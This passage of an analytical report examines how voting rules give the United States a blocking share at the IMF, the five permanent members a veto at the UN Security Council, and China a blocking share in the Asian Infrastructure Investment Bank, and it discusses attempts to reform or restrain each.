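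As of October 2026, members have agreed on little beyond these principles. According to the Bretton Woods Project's *Spring Meetings 2026 wrap up* (2026), the seventeenth review cannot conclude until Congress approves the money for the sixteenth. The articles require a general review at least every five years, which puts the next deadline at the end of 2028. Bessent has said that any realignment should be based on a new formula, which would need American votes.

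### What the current formula would do

A Boston University simulation by Colodenco and colleagues shows why the United States might object to the existing formula. It estimates what would happen if members set all quotas, old and new, exactly as the formula prescribes.

| Member or group | Actual quota share | Share under the formula | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 17.43% | 14.78% | −2.65 |
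| Euro area and United Kingdom | 26.48% | 22.07% | −4.40 |
| Japan | 6.47% | 4.34% | −2.13 |
| China | 6.40% | 14.61% | +8.21 |
| All other developing countries | 32.04% | 31.79% | −0.25 |
| Poorest quarter of countries | 3.44% | 2.85% | −0.59 |

After the conversion to votes, the United States would have 13.99% and China would rise from 6.08% to 13.84%. Neither could block an 85% decision alone, as only the United States can now, but each would need a partner with only a little more than 1% of the votes. The Europeans could still block such a decision together.

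The simulation is an extreme case, since members normally apply the formula only to new quotas, if at all. Its data also include the pandemic years, which affected countries unevenly. But even a partial realignment could end the United States' ability to block decisions, because its margin is so thin. If members moved every quota about 60% of the way from its actual to its calculated share, the American share would fall to 15.8%, the level at which the United States can no longer block.

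### Why China stayed

China has the largest gap between economic weight and votes of any IMF member, and its dissatisfaction helped motivate the creation of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank. It has nevertheless remained in the IMF and the World Bank, and has benefited from membership. Reforms after the financial crisis of 2008–2009 made it the third-largest member of both, according to the Congressional Research Service. A Chinese citizen has by custom held a new deputy managing director post at the IMF since 2011, and another has been a managing director at the World Bank since 2024. The World Bank and the Asian Development Bank lent China more than $17 billion between 2020 and 2025, and Chinese officials have said they value the project standards and expertise that come with these loans.

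If China left, it would lose these posts and its say over an institution that lends to many countries that owe China money. It has pressed for reform from inside instead. In October 2024, China stressed the need for full ratification of the sixteenth review, according to the Bretton Woods Project's *IMFC Chair's statement analysis Annual Meetings 2024* (2024). The increase under that review leaves China's share unchanged, but the realignment China wants comes after it. In its *2026 Spring Meetings Final Communique* (2026), the G-24, a group of developing countries, also called on members to complete the sixteenth review and make progress on the seventeenth.

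China's long wait at the IMF fits Lipscy's argument that voting shares change slowly where members have few alternatives. Recent events at the World Bank, which he found more flexible than the IMF, fit the argument less well. The Bank's latest shareholding review ended without any realignment, and the next is due in 2030. According to a document for the Bank's ministerial committee, quoted by the Bretton Woods Project, there was "not sufficient support for issuing new shares". The United States cannot block a capital increase at the Bank on its own, so other members must have been reluctant too.

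### Should votes follow money?

Defenders of the Fund's voting system usually argue that members who contribute more of the money it lends should have more say over how that money is used. The Diriyah principles similarly tie voice in the Fund to responsibilities, including "effective support of the IMF". The United States has committed more than $180 billion, according to GZERO Media's *The IMF has survived Trump's hostility toward global institutions*. Under one vote per state, borrowers could outvote the members that finance their loans, and the largest contributors might withdraw.

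Some evidence suggests that weighted votes help keep the United States in the IMF. Early in his second term, President Trump withdrew from 66 international bodies but not from the IMF. GZERO Media attributes this partly to the American vote share and power to block decisions. But the IMF also scaled back its work on climate and gender under pressure from the administration, so the votes may not have been decisive.

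Some American policymakers have another reason to oppose a larger share for China. The Congressional Research Service lists reports that Chinese officials pressed the World Bank to improve their country's rating in a major publication and blocked a report on state-owned firms, and that Chinese creditors held up debt relief for developing countries. A larger vote share could make such pressure more effective, but keeping China's share small has reportedly not prevented it.

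Critics answer that votes no longer match economic weight. Advanced economies have 60% of the votes but a little over 40% of world output at purchasing power parity. Japan, with 3.5% of world output on this measure, has slightly more votes than China, which has over 18% of output. Germany's quota equals that of all African countries combined. The G-24 argues that such under-representation damages the Fund's legitimacy, which could make governments less willing to ask for its loans or follow its advice. The gap is smaller at market exchange rates, which give developing countries less weight, but China's share of votes is far below its share of output on either measure.

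The defence based on contributions is weakest in China's case. China cannot buy more votes at will, because a larger quota needs 85% approval. The Congressional Research Service notes that China has been willing to pay more where it was allowed to, mostly where the money brought few or no extra votes. In 2022, by the Service's figures, the Fund had $687 billion in quotas and $708 billion in supplementary pledges, so more than half of its resources came from outside the quotas that determine votes.

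Poor countries have a different complaint, and a remedy for China could make their position worse. If members applied the current formula in full, China's quota share would rise by more than eight percentage points, while the shares of sub-Saharan Africa and Latin America would fall. More basic votes would help most developing countries but reduce China's share. Colodenco and colleagues therefore propose raising the weight of GDP in the formula to 85%, compressing the differences between members more strongly, increasing basic votes and protecting the shares of the poorest. They considered only reforms that would let the United States and Europe keep their power to block decisions without giving China the same power, because they judged that no others could pass. Like the founders in 1944, they looked for a formula that would fit a distribution of power the leading members could accept.

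## What did the great powers gain from the UN veto, and have attempts to restrain it worked?

Each of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council has a veto that, unlike the American blocking share at the IMF, does not depend on economic weight. The Council can authorise the use of force and impose sanctions that bind every UN member, so its veto is probably the most valuable in any international body.

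### The bargain of 1945

At the Yalta conference in February 1945, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States agreed that permanent members of the future UN Security Council could veto substantive decisions but not procedural ones. This "Yalta formula" became Article 27(3) of the UN Charter. The Council now has five permanent and ten elected members, and a substantive decision needs nine votes in favour and no permanent member against. By long practice, a permanent member that abstains does not block the decision. Under the same article, a party to a dispute must abstain when the Council votes on settling the dispute peacefully under Chapter VI of the Charter, but not when it votes on sanctions or force under Chapter VII.

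The Banzhaf index measures a member's voting power under this rule by how often its vote is decisive. If no member abstains, a draft passes when all five permanent members and at least four elected members support it, which can happen in 848 ways. Each permanent member is decisive in all 848, while each elected member is decisive only in the 84 where exactly three of the other nine elected members vote with it. Each permanent member therefore has 16.7% of the voting power, and each elected member about 1.7%.

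For smaller states the new rule was also a step back from the League of Nations, where any Council member could block action. The major powers argued that this had led to gridlock. *Living with the Veto* (2026), a study by the non-profit Security Council Report, gives two further reasons for reserving the veto to the major powers. The League had faltered without the United States, and a veto gave the strongest states a reason to commit to its successor. Enforcement might also involve those states' own armed forces, and other governments understood that the major powers would want to be able to refuse.

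When delegates met in San Francisco to finish the Charter, some objected that the veto violated the sovereign equality of states. They also warned that naming the permanent members in the Charter would make it hard for the UN to adapt as power shifted. Some fought hardest against extending the veto to the peaceful settlement of disputes, where no great power would have to send troops. The four sponsoring governments replied in a joint statement that nobody could expect the permanent members to accept a duty to act on a decision they had opposed. Senator Tom Connally, a US delegate, told the objectors that if they went home and reported that they had defeated the veto, they would also have to say, "We tore up the Charter!", and he then tore up his own copy.

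The objectors gave way because the likely alternative was no organisation, or one without the states whose forces it would need. In April 2026, Colombia's delegate recalled that the country had opposed the veto in San Francisco but accepted it to secure an organisation that the world needed, according to the United Nations' *Intergovernmental negotiations on the question of equitable representation*, a machine transcript of talks on Council reform.

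This outcome fits the expectation that leading states will not let others outvote them on the use of force. It fits less well with the idea that the states most able to manage alone get the most protection. China and France were far weaker than the United States in 1945, yet they received the same veto. Founders can give one member 16% of the votes and another 6%, but they can't give a member part of a veto. The Charter also has no provision for withdrawing the veto from a declining power.

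### Who has used it, and when

From 1946 to the end of 2025, permanent members cast 320 vetoes on 264 draft resolutions and amendments. Security Council Report takes these figures from a count by Loraine Sievers and Sam Daws, who wrote the standard handbook on the Council's procedure.

| Permanent member | Vetoes | Main pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union/Russia | 155 | Membership applications in the Cold War, Syria since 2011 |
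| United States | 94 | Mostly drafts it considered harmful to Israel |
| United Kingdom | 30 | Southern Africa in the 1960s to 1980s, none since 1989 |
| China | 21 | 15 since 2007, all of them together with Russia |
| France | 18 | Southern Africa in the 1970s and 1980s, none since 1989 |

The members' totals add up to 318. The other two vetoes were cast in private meetings on choosing a Secretary-General, and the official summaries do not record which member was responsible.

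A permanent member needs its veto only when a draft it opposes would otherwise get nine votes, so it tends to use the veto more when it has fewer allies. The legal scholar Michael Scharf divides the Cold War into two periods that follow this pattern. Until 1965 the General Assembly leaned towards the West, and the Soviet Union vetoed often while the United States never did. Of the 96 vetoes the Soviet Union cast during the Cold War, 37 kept out applicants for UN membership, many of whom would have added to the Western majority. Decolonisation then changed the Assembly, and the United States cast its first veto in March 1970. It has used the veto more than any other member since. France and the United Kingdom were similarly isolated over southern Africa, and they joined the United States in vetoing ten drafts on South Africa and Namibia between 1974 and 1981.

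In the 1990s, when the United States was dominant and the permanent members got on relatively well, they vetoed only ten drafts, the fewest of any decade. Between 2015 and 2024 they vetoed 37, compared with 30 in the previous 25 years. Fourteen of the 37 concerned the Syrian civil war. Seven drafts failed in 2024, the most since 1986. Isolation does not fully explain the use of the veto, because China has often abstained when Russia vetoed a draft alone, although both regularly face the same Western opponents.

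In 2026 permanent members vetoed at least three more drafts by the end of October:

- On 7 April, Russia and China blocked a draft on security in the Strait of Hormuz. Russia argued that the text would implicitly have legalised the use of force against Iran.
- On 17 September, they blocked an American draft to extend UN monitoring of sanctions on Iran. The vote was 11 in favour and two against with two abstentions, as Massoud (2026), in *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring*, reported.
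- On 30 October, Russia alone blocked an American draft that endorsed Moroccan sovereignty over Western Sahara and would have ended the UN peacekeeping mission there. The Rio Times' *Russia Vetoes US Sahara Draft Backed by 11* (2026) again gives 11 votes in favour.

After the vote on Western Sahara, Russia proposed its own draft to extend the mission by a year. *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated*, an Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News, records three votes in favour, one against and 11 abstentions. The draft fell six votes short, so the United States did not need its veto. Russia calls this kind of defeat a "hidden veto" and attributes it to the West's overrepresentation on the Council. A power that can persuade seven members not to support a draft can block it without a veto, and the count of vetoes will not include the case.

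### Promises of restraint

Because amending the Charter is so difficult, most reformers have tried to change how permanent members use the veto. In 2001 a commission set up by Canada asked them not to veto military intervention to protect people from mass killing when a majority supported it, unless their own vital interests were at stake. World leaders left such a request out of their 2005 summit declaration, reportedly under pressure from China, Russia and the United States. In 2012 five small states proposed that the General Assembly make a similar request and ask permanent members to explain their vetoes in writing. They withdrew the proposal after the permanent members objected and the UN's chief lawyer advised that it would need a two-thirds majority.

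Two voluntary pledges followed in 2015. France and Mexico proposed that the permanent members agree collectively not to use the veto in cases of mass atrocity. By March 2026, 107 states had endorsed the idea, but France was still the only permanent member to do so. A group of smaller states called ACT (Accountability, Coherence and Transparency) drew up a code of conduct for every state that might sit on the Council. Its 130 signatories include France and the United Kingdom but no other permanent member. They promise not to vote against a credible draft that would prevent or end genocide, crimes against humanity or war crimes. The United Kingdom insisted on the word "credible", which leaves each government to judge which drafts qualify.

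France and the United Kingdom gave up little by making the pledges, since neither had cast a veto since December 1989. A similar pledge by Russia or the United States would have applied to Syria or Gaza, over which they have used the veto repeatedly. Their refusal is therefore unsurprising, as is the increase in vetoes after 2015. The pledges may make it harder for France and the United Kingdom to resume using the veto, but both had stopped using it 25 years earlier.

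More signatures would not be enough either, because members would still have to agree on the facts and on a resolution's likely consequences. Russia's delegate made this argument in April 2026, using Libya as his example. No member vetoed the Council's 2011 resolution on Libya. In Russia's view, the military operation that followed went well beyond the text, destroyed the Libyan state and destabilised much of Africa. Governments that expect others to go beyond a humanitarian mandate will not give up their power to veto it.

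### Explaining a veto in public

In April 2022 the General Assembly adopted a resolution led by Liechtenstein, usually known as the veto initiative. Whenever a permanent member casts a veto, the Assembly must now meet within ten working days to debate the subject, unless it is already holding an emergency session on it. The vetoing member gets priority on the list of speakers. It need not speak, but every member that cast a veto up to the end of 2025 did so. After the September 2026 veto on Iran sanctions, the Assembly met on 1 October, the tenth working day, according to Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026).

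Eighty-three states co-sponsored the resolution, including France, the United Kingdom and the United States. Security Council Report suggests several reasons why these three veto holders supported a check on the veto. Russia had invaded Ukraine two months earlier and had vetoed a draft deploring the invasion, so the resolution was an indirect way to criticise Russia. France and the United Kingdom did not expect to have vetoes of their own to explain, and the other 26 EU members had already signed, which put pressure on France. Most American vetoes concern Israel and the Palestinians, a subject the Assembly already debates in an emergency session first convened in 1997.

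Under this check, a veto holder therefore only has to give a speech and face a day or two of criticism. It does not seem to have deterred anyone. India's delegate counted 24 vetoes on 20 drafts between the adoption of the resolution and April 2026, about five drafts a year, compared with an average of 3.7 a year from 2015 to 2024. Security Council Report also concludes that the initiative has not curtailed the veto. The wars in Ukraine and Gaza gave the permanent members more to disagree about, so vetoes might have been even more frequent without the initiative, though nobody has shown this. Australia welcomed a fall from eight vetoes in 2024 to four in 2025, but members had cast at least five more by the end of October 2026.

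The initiative may matter more for what happens after a veto. Denmark's delegate thought that the elected members' unity had helped the Council agree to renew cross-border aid to Syria in 2022, after Russia had vetoed an earlier text. The Assembly can also act itself. Under the 1950 Uniting for Peace procedure, any nine Council members can refer a deadlocked question to an emergency session of the Assembly. The referral counts as procedural, so no permanent member can veto it. The Council has used this route eight times, most recently over Ukraine in February 2022.

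The Assembly can only recommend action, but its recommendations sometimes have practical results. In 2022 it called for a register of the damage caused by Russia's aggression against Ukraine, and the Council of Europe set one up six months later. In 2016 it created a body to collect evidence of crimes in Syria while the Council was divided. Such measures reduce what a veto achieves without changing the right to use it, but they cannot replace the Council when binding sanctions are needed.

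### Abstaining from one's own disputes

Some governments want to revive the exception in Article 27(3), under which a party to a dispute must abstain. Members observed it at first. The UN's record of Council practice lists eight such abstentions between 1946 and 1951: four by India, three by the United Kingdom and one by Egypt. But one scholar found 16 failures to comply between 1952 and 1990. In 1960 Argentina cited the rule when it did not take part in a vote on Israel's removal of the Nazi fugitive Adolf Eichmann from Argentina. Clear cases of compliance since then have been extremely rare.

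When Russia vetoed a draft resolution on the planned referendum in Crimea in 2014, no Council member invoked the rule in explaining its vote. The other permanent members may have feared that someone would use it against them later. Many more states have raised it since the invasion of Ukraine in 2022. According to Security Council Report's *In Hindsight*, Liechtenstein and 13 other states circulated a draft Assembly resolution on 27 March 2026 to clarify who counts as a party to a dispute. As Liechtenstein's delegate described the draft in April, a state would be a party if it had threatened or used armed force in violation of the Charter, or had a competing territorial claim with another state. Council members would put on record whether they thought the rule applied, and the Council would report to the Assembly whenever someone invoked it.

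This proposal would cost a veto holder more than a pledge or a debate, because it would take away its vote on some matters where its interests are greatest. The permanent members have an obvious reason to resist, and the proposal leaves them several ways out:

- The duty applies to votes on peaceful settlement. A permanent member could still veto sanctions or force against itself under Chapter VII.
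- Members often leave a draft's legal basis vague in order to reach agreement, so a state can argue that Chapter VI does not apply.
- A state can claim that the Council is dealing with a "situation" and not a "dispute".
- The draft's two tests concern a member's own quarrels. They would not stop the United States from voting on a dispute between Israel and the Palestinians.

Mexico wanted a wider test that would also cover states giving substantial military support to one side in an armed conflict on the Council's agenda. That would close part of the last gap, but it would also give more permanent members a reason to object. The Council applies Article 27 itself, so an Assembly resolution could put pressure on a member but could not discount its vote. Nor could an advisory opinion from the International Court of Justice, which some lawyers have suggested seeking. The decades of neglect suggest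 that a written limit on a veto has little effect when all the veto holders benefit from ignoring it.

### Recording threatened vetoes

Some of the veto's effects don't appear in the voting record. If a permanent member signals that it will block a draft, the sponsors may weaken the text or never put it to a vote. Diplomats call this a "hidden" or "pocket" veto, though Russia uses "hidden veto" in a different sense. Security Council Report lists Rwanda, Sri Lanka and Sudan among the cases in which such threats prevented meaningful action.

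A pocket veto, or threat to veto, has few consequences for the member that uses it, because the Assembly has to hold a debate only when someone casts a veto. Public scrutiny of formal vetoes could therefore encourage members to rely on threats instead. Pocket vetoes also make the trend in formal vetoes hard to interpret. The count for a year might be low because members agreed or because sponsors had given up, and a high count might include drafts that sponsors put forward to embarrass an opponent, as Russia accuses Western states of doing.

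Security Council Report proposes that a think tank or university systematically document veto threats. It would record what the draft contained, which member made the threat and how, and whether the parties dispute the account. Explicit threats are often reported in anecdotes, but implicit ones are harder to establish, and a member could deny either. No such register exists yet, so nobody knows whether it would restrain the permanent members. It would at least give scholars a better measure of the veto's effects than a count of formal votes.

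### The lock on structural reform

Under Article 108 of the Charter, an amendment needs the votes of two thirds of the UN's members, currently 129 of 193. Two thirds must also ratify it, including all five permanent members. Each of the five can therefore block any amendment that would weaken its veto, as the United States can protect its blocking share at the IMF. A permanent member can stop an amendment without voting against it if its legislature fails to ratify it, just as Congress delayed the IMF's 2010 reform.

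Members have enlarged the Council once, in the 1960s, from 11 seats to 15, and every permanent member accepted the change because all the new seats were elected ones. By the Banzhaf index, the permanent five's combined share of voting power fell from about 90%, when decisions needed seven votes out of 11, to 83% now, but their ability to block decisions did not change. India argues, contrary to the index, that the enlargement increased the veto holders' relative power, because there are now ten elected members to the permanent five, up from six.

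The main proposals for another enlargement disagree about who should get permanent seats and whether those seats should carry a veto.

| Group | New permanent seats | Veto for new permanent members |
|---|---|---|
| G4 (Brazil, Germany, India, Japan) | Yes, including seats for themselves | In principle, but unused until a review after 15 years decides |
| African Group | Two for Africa | Yes, as long as anyone has one |
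| Uniting for Consensus (Italy, Pakistan, South Korea and nine others) | None, only more elected seats | None, and limits on the existing veto |

The G4 propose to separate permanent seats from use of the veto. New permanent members would in principle have the same rights as the old ones, but would not use the veto until members had decided the matter at a review 15 years after the reform. Germany presents this as realism, and points out that France and the United Kingdom have gone decades without using theirs. The proposal is the reverse of a sunset clause, because the G4 would start without the veto and have to win support to get it. The present five would have no reason to hurry that decision, and if the review ended in disagreement, the G4 would have permanent seats but no usable veto.

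African states reject this kind of delay. The model they submitted in April 2026 asks for two permanent seats with the veto and two more elected seats. They oppose the veto in principle and would prefer to abolish it, but while it exists, they regard a permanent seat without it as second-class and a new form of Africa's historical exclusion. Their delegate told the April meeting that Africa does not support transitional arrangements that defer the question. The G4 describe their position as aligned with Africa's, but although the two agree in principle, they differ on the timetable.

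Uniting for Consensus opposes any new permanent seats. Its members argue that more vetoes would mean more paralysis, and that only regular elections make Council members accountable. Pakistan, which does not want India to have a permanent seat, suggested expanding the Council to as many as 26 members and keeping the proportion of votes needed to pass a resolution, which would mean 16 votes. The five permanent members would then need the support of 11 elected members, instead of four, to pass a resolution, but any one of them could still block it. Pakistan hopes that a veto against a larger majority would be more embarrassing. The G4 reply that adding only elected seats would leave the basic imbalance of power in place.

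Other governments want to change the veto itself. Malaysia proposes that a veto should count only if at least two permanent members cast it, three elected members support them and the Assembly agrees by a simple majority. Russia and China acted together over the Strait of Hormuz and over Iran, but the United States has been alone in vetoing drafts on Gaza. The two-member condition would therefore restrict the United States much more than Russia or China, and the United States could refuse to ratify the change.

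The five permanent members also show little sign of changing their positions. France supports permanent seats for the G4 and two African states, and considers it legitimate for candidates to ask for the veto. At an Assembly debate in November 2025, the United States opposed any "alteration or expansion" of the veto and Russia rejected limits on it, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Delegates Demand Overhaul of Security Council Veto* (2025). Either country's opposition would be enough to stop an amendment.

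The other UN members have not agreed on an amendment to put to the permanent members. The United Nations' *Reform of the Security Council* (2026), a machine transcript of the meeting on 15 June, shows how divided they remained after 17 years of negotiations. World leaders had asked in 2024 for a "consolidated model" combining the proposals, but the session ended without one. The G4 and many developing countries wanted to put all the positions in one document and negotiate from it. Uniting for Consensus, the Arab Group and others wanted to agree on the principles first. The diplomats chairing the talks had suggested "fixed regional seats" as a compromise, but the G4 objected that this ignored the majority's wish for more permanent seats. By the G4's count, more than 110 states had supported adding both permanent and elected seats. Uniting for Consensus disputed such claims, and 110 is still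 short of the 129 that an amendment needs.

### The veto as a guard against war

Defenders of the veto argue that its main purpose is to prevent the UN from taking sides in a war between great powers. If a majority could order sanctions or military action against Russia, China or the United States, the outvoted power would probably resist, and the members that tried to enforce the decision might have to fight it. China's delegate called the veto a safety valve in April 2026, arguing that it keeps the Council from authorising force too quickly and leaves time for diplomacy. Russia's delegate doubted that the UN could have survived even ten years of the Cold War without it.

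Maggi and Morelli's model of voting without an enforcer supports part of this argument. A nuclear power facing a threat to its security is unlikely to comply with a decision it voted against. A veto prevents decisions that members could not enforce. It also keeps rivals in the organisation, where they can still agree on other matters. Even during the Cold War, the Council imposed mandatory sanctions on Southern Rhodesia and an arms embargo on South Africa.

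The veto can stop the Council from acting, but it doesn't stop member states from acting without the Council. NATO went to war over Kosovo in 1999 without the Council's authorisation, largely because it expected a Russian veto. Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 and then vetoed the Council's response. The absence of direct war between great powers since 1945 is weak evidence that the veto prevents such wars, because nuclear weapons and alliances could also explain it.

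The argument also covers only some of the decisions that permanent members have blocked. A vote to use force against a nuclear power might well start a war, but it's much harder to see how admitting a new UN member, delivering aid across the Syrian border or extending the work of a panel of sanctions experts would have started one. The states that objected in San Francisco to a veto over peaceful settlement had already noticed this difference. Limiting the veto to sanctions and the use of force would keep most of the protection its defenders describe, but Article 108 allows any permanent member to block the change.

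## What did China keep for itself in the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, and why did US allies join?

China has about 6% of the votes at the IMF and cannot raise its share without American consent. It had a large part in writing the rules of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB), which it founded to lend for roads, power lines and other infrastructure. President Xi Jinping proposed the bank in October 2013, and representatives of 57 countries gathered in Beijing in June 2015 for the signing of its founding articles. China has slightly more than the quarter of the votes needed to block the bank's most important decisions, although the articles do not name any country as a veto holder.

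### How China reached 26%

Article 28, in the text published as the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Articles of Agreement of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank* (2015), gives members three kinds of votes:

- Share votes: one for each $100,000 share a member holds.
- Founder votes: 600 for each founding member.
- Basic votes: an equal portion of 12% of all votes.

Since basic votes are 12% of a total that includes them, the other two kinds make up 88%, and

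total votes = (share votes + founder votes) ÷ 0.88.

The Chinese government's summary of the articles, *《亚洲基础设施投资银行协定》主要内容* (gov.cn, 2015), gives the numbers for this formula. The founders subscribed to 981,514 shares, of which China took 297,804, or 30.34%. With 57 founders, the votes are as follows.

| Kind of vote | China | All founders |
|---|---|---|
| Share votes | 297,804 | 981,514 |
| Founder votes | 600 | 34,200 |
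| Basic votes | 2,430 | 138,506 |
| Total | 300,834 | 1,154,220 |

China therefore had 26.06% of the votes, as its government announced. Higashikokubaru (2015), in *Doing the Math on AIIB Governance*, calculated the same figure from the published articles.

A supermajority decision in the AIIB needs the support of two thirds of the governors, one from each member, who must together hold at least three quarters of the votes. China could block such a decision alone, with about 12,300 votes to spare. No other member came close. The Lowy Institute's *Four observations about AIIB's Articles of Agreement* lists India with 7.5% of the votes, Russia with 5.92%, Germany with 4.15%, South Korea with 3.5% and Australia with 3.46%. Together these five had 24.5%, just too little to block.

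The 20 founders from outside the region, most of them European, could together block a supermajority. They held nearly a quarter of the capital, and their basic and founder votes raised their share of the votes to slightly more than a quarter. They could also block by number, because a supermajority needed 38 of the 57 members and only 37 would have remained without them.

### What needs China's consent

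*Governance of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank in Comparative Context* (Lichtenstein 2018), by the bank's first general counsel, sets out which decisions need which majority.

| Who decides, and by what majority | Main decisions | Can China block alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Governors: two thirds of members with three quarters of votes | Electing or removing the president, increasing the capital, raising one member's subscription, changing the board, most amendments | Yes |
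| Directors: three quarters of votes | Major operational and financial policies, delegating authority to the president | Yes |
| Governors: more than half of members with more than half of votes | Admitting members, new types of financing, subsidiaries | No |
| Directors: more than half of votes cast | Ordinary loans and other investments | No |

In December 2025 AIIB's directors approved a revised policy on complaints from people affected by projects, and the *Minutes of the Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025) record a majority of three quarters of total votes. But when the directors approved a loan of up to $75 million to a Turkish company in August 2026, the *Minutes of the Virtual Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2026) mention no special majority.

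China cannot pass an ordinary loan alone. If every member votes, it needs partners with about another 24% of the votes. Ransdell (2018) reports in *Institutional Innovation by the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank* that some negotiators expected China to find these partners easily, reasoning that members from the region hold most of the votes and that many would side with China.

Unlike the American veto at the World Bank, China's covers capital increases and the choice of president. The World Bank's president has always been American and the Asian Development Bank's always Japanese, but only by custom, since neither country has enough votes to block a candidate alone. The Center for Global Development's *I Just Read the AIIB's Articles of Agreement* (2015) judged China's veto to be broader than earlier accounts had suggested. But Ransdell notes that some changes that need a supermajority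 in the AIIB would require a charter amendment at the Asian Development Bank, where Japan and the United States, with 12.7% of the votes each, can together block most amendments.

### Was the blocking share a "natural result"?

When the founders signed the articles, Chinese vice finance minister Shi Yaobin said that China had not sought a veto and that its vote share was a "natural result" of the rules, according to AJOT's *China to hold some veto powers in new Asian bank* (2015), a Reuters report. AIIB was more direct in a 2020 prospectus, telling investors that any member with over 25% of the votes could effectively block decisions that need a supermajority.

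Shi was right that China's share followed from a general formula. The founders allocated 75 percent of the capital to the Asian region, which includes Australia and the Pacific, and 25 percent to the rest of the world. Within each group they allocated shares mainly by GDP, measured with the same blend of market exchange rates and purchasing power parity as in the IMF's quota formula. A three-quarters voting threshold is also common among development banks.

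But the founders chose the formula, and the percentage they set for basic votes gave China a blocking share. If the AIIB had set basic votes at 20% of the total, as the Asian Development Bank does, China would have had 23.9% of the votes with the same capital. Any percentage above about 16% would have put China below a quarter. Ransdell observes that the lower percentage suited China as the largest shareholder, although this does not prove that China insisted on it for that reason.

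Ransdell also relays reports from negotiators that China was willing to give up its blocking share if Japan and the United States joined as founders. The offer does not appear in the articles, since neither country joined. It might have been a small concession, because Japan's entry would probably have removed the blocking share anyway. If Japan had taken a stake no larger than Australia's, and the other regional members had given up equal proportions of theirs to make room, China's share of the votes would have fallen to about 24.7%. A Japanese stake based on GDP would have been much larger. American entry would have made almost no difference to China's share, because American shares would have come out of the quarter reserved for countries outside the region. China would mainly have been agreeing not to ask for a higher threshold or some other special protection.

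### Why new members cannot end it

In 2015 the Chinese government also said that new members would gradually dilute China's share. Membership has since almost doubled, to 111 approved members in September 2026 according to Xinhua's *AIIB annual meeting eyes greater development impact, innovation* (2026), though some may not have completed the formalities. Yet China's share rose to 26.64% in May 2018, and a September 2023 newsletter item, International Intrigue's *China's development bank just got a tad bigger*, still puts it at 26.6%. One reason is that the figure of 26.06% was calculated as if all 57 signatories would join and pay for their shares. An AIIB filing (2019) shows that three had still not ratified by May 2019, and that members had subscribed to about 964,000 shares, not 981,514.

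Zeynalova (2025) reports in *AIIB's approved membership rises to 111* that new members receive shares nobody has yet taken up, so they cannot dilute China's voting power much. The bank's articles authorise one million shares. If other members took up every remaining share and all 111 approved members joined, China would have about 25.5% of the votes. Admitting more countries would reduce its portion of the basic votes, but its share of total votes could not fall below about 25.4% while the capital stayed the same.

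China's share of the vote could fall further only if the bank issued new shares, and China can block any capital increase. If China agreed to one, it would have the right to buy new shares in proportion to its existing holding, and members can abolish that right only unanimously. China would therefore lose its blocking share only if it chose to let other members buy more. A capital increase of just over 2%, bought entirely by other members, would be enough to bring China down to a quarter of the vote.

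Ransdell thinks Japan might still end China's narrow veto by joining later. Other members could admit Japan without China's consent, since admission needs only half the members and half the votes. But in 2015 the unallocated pool contained 18,486 shares, half as many as Australia holds, so Japan could hardly get a stake that matched its economy unless the bank increased its capital or existing members gave up shares.

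The bank's growth may make this question practical. It has approved more than $79 billion for projects and plans to double annual financing to about $20 billion by 2030. The articles limit its outstanding loans and investments to the sum of its subscribed capital, reserves and retained earnings. Governors can raise the limit to as much as two and a half times that sum or increase the capital, but either decision needs a supermajority. China therefore has a say in how far the bank can expand, as well as in its own dilution.

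### Why American allies joined

The United States initially cautioned other countries against joining. Australia, Britain, Germany, Italy, the Philippines and South Korea joined anyway, leaving Japan, the United States and Canada as the main absentees in 2015. Canada has since joined, according to an AIIB fact sheet (2026), but Japan and the United States have not.

The allies could not have stopped the bank by staying out. China had already organised 22 Asian countries behind a memorandum in October 2014. The articles could take effect once ten signatories with half the subscribed capital had ratified them, and China alone had 30%. A government that refused to join would therefore have given up its votes and its part in drafting the rules. Gruber's "go-it-alone power" describes this situation well, although countries outside Asia had less to lose by staying out than Mexico did.

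Joining was also fairly cheap. Australia subscribed $3.7 billion, but members pay in only a fifth of their subscription, over several years. The rest is callable, meaning the bank can demand it only if it cannot otherwise meet its liabilities. Australia owed about $740 million in cash for roughly 3.5% of the votes. Ransdell suggests that after China proposed doubling the bank's capital, the high bill discouraged countries outside the region from bargaining for more votes.

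Early members received some extra influence. Each founder has 600 extra votes and the right to appoint a director or alternate director, permanently or in rotation with others. The 600 votes matter little to Germany but more to the smallest founders, which have only a few thousand votes in all. The first five vice-presidents came from Britain, France, Germany, India and Indonesia.

India had more to gain from the bank's loans than the US allies, which had to weigh American disapproval. It became the second-largest shareholder and borrowed for projects including an extension of the Chennai metro. In early 2018 it was the only member with a director to itself, while China shared one with Hong Kong.

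Governments received these benefits but may have joined for other reasons. Their public explanations at the time were general. The Swiss economics minister, for example, called the AIIB a "necessary supplement" to other development banks and stressed international standards of transparency and governance. The prospect of winning contracts is a weaker explanation than it might seem, because the bank lets companies from any country, member or not, bid on its projects.

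The articles also limit what China can do to other members. Each member can veto bank financing for projects on its own territory. Members can leave at any time, and only a unanimous vote can change that right. Daßler and colleagues would expect this combination of majority voting and a protected right to leave in a bank where one member has so many votes.

If the United States and Japan had joined, they would have had smaller roles than they were used to. No country outside the region could have obtained a blocking share under the original rules, since even buying all the shares reserved for such countries would have given the United States only about 21.5% of the votes. Japan would have ranked below China in a bank that competed with the Asian Development Bank, where Japan and the United States are the largest shareholders. The articles offered no observer or associate status, which Ransdell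 thinks might have attracted one of the two countries.

Lichtenstein recounts that the United States was also reluctant at first to join the Inter-American Development Bank and the Asian Development Bank, partly because they might compete with the World Bank. It joined both after its foreign policy changed. It joined the Asian Development Bank because it wanted to improve its standing in Southeast Asia during the Vietnam War. Its rivalry with China gave it a reason to stay out of the AIIB. Congress would presumably also have had to approve the money, and in June 2015 it had still not approved the 2010 IMF reform.

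### What China has done with its position

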